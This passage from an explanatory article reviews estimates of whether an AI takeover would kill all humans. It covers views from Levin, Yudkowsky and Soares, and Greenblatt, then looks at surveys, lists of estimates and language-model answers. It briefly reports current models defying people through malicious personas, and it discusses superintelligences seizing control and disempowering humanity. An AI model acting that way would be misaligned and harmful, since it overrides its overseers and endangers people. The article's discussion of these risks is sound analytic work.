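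Levin is also pessimistic because he thinks AIs may not behave rationally. He thinks that when current models defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. A superintelligence might similarly become set on killing everyone at great risk to itself, even if sparing them would take few resources. This possibility weakens estimates like Greenblatt's, which mostly assume that an AI acts sensibly on its motives. But it doesn't clearly make extinction more likely, since an irrational AI might also spare people for no good reason.

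### The near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost any takeover by a superintelligence would kill everyone, and that a superintelligence built soon would almost certainly take over. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like today's methods and understanding, "would be a death sentence". He expects training to give AIs strange aims that nobody chose, and people to die as a side effect of how the AIs use the world's resources.

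The chance that AIs take over and exterminate humans is the chance of takeover multiplied by the chance of extermination given takeover, so near-certainty is hard to reach. If each is 90%, the product is 81%. The product can exceed 95% only if both exceed 95%.

Soares and Greenblatt disagree partly about what counts as death. In response to the notes, Soares said they agreed that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future and at best leave humans as something like zoo animals. He thinks the possibility of an AI selling copies of people to aliens is too exotic, and too much like death, to mention when explaining the basic danger. He has also said he can't rule out with high confidence that humans would get a small future of this kind.

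Greenblatt says that counting uploads without informed consent as deaths hardly changes his estimates, because he expects AIs that want to spare people to keep many of them physically alive. The remaining disagreement is about whether AIs would have enough reason to do that. Greenblatt also thinks people shouldn't change their plans much if they come to believe that extinction after a takeover is 10% likely rather than 90%, since humanity would lose control of its future either way.

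### What surveys and lists of estimates measure

Surveys rarely ask about extinction separately from disempowerment. The largest source of figures is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Newer surveys have borrowed or adapted this question.

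| Who answered | What the question covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Mean 50.5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
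| AI experts, May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about the subject, and people who work on AI safety are more likely than others to think the danger is serious. Neither group represents experts in general. A person who answers 25% to the combined question might think extinction is almost that likely or barely possible. One of the 59 leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

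In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel of AI experts estimated the chance that a catastrophe related to AI would kill more than 10% of people within five years. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Such a catastrophe could come from people misusing AI, without any takeover, and almost 90% of people could survive it. A low estimate also doesn't rule out a takeover that kills few people.

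Members of the public gave a 35% chance that AI will cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026) announced a survey of American national security professionals, most of whom put the risk of an "AI-caused catastrophe" at or above what they would tolerate in pursuing global leadership in AI. Their answers may be only weak evidence about extinction, depending on what each person meant by a catastrophe.

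Asking AI researchers what worries them can give a different impression from asking how likely they think extinction is. Ananya Karanam describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and concludes that their main worries differ from the extinction warnings in the headlines. But a researcher can worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction.

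Lists of individual estimates also mix different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents a range from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Yudkowsky above 95%, and warns that people define "doom" in different ways. It introduces the list as estimates of extinction risk, but the 46% it gives for Christiano is his probability that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That includes takeovers that people survive and permanent human dictatorships. He put the probability that most humans die in that period at 20%, with more than half of that from a takeover. The critical essay *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* gives 2.6% for misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone", which implies a probability of at most 2.6% for extinction by misaligned AI.

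The language models' answers add little independent evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked models from 33 developers the researchers' question, five times each. Their answers probably reflect what people have written about the risk, including the results of earlier surveys. Agreement among 241 models trained on much the same text is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who have each studied the question.
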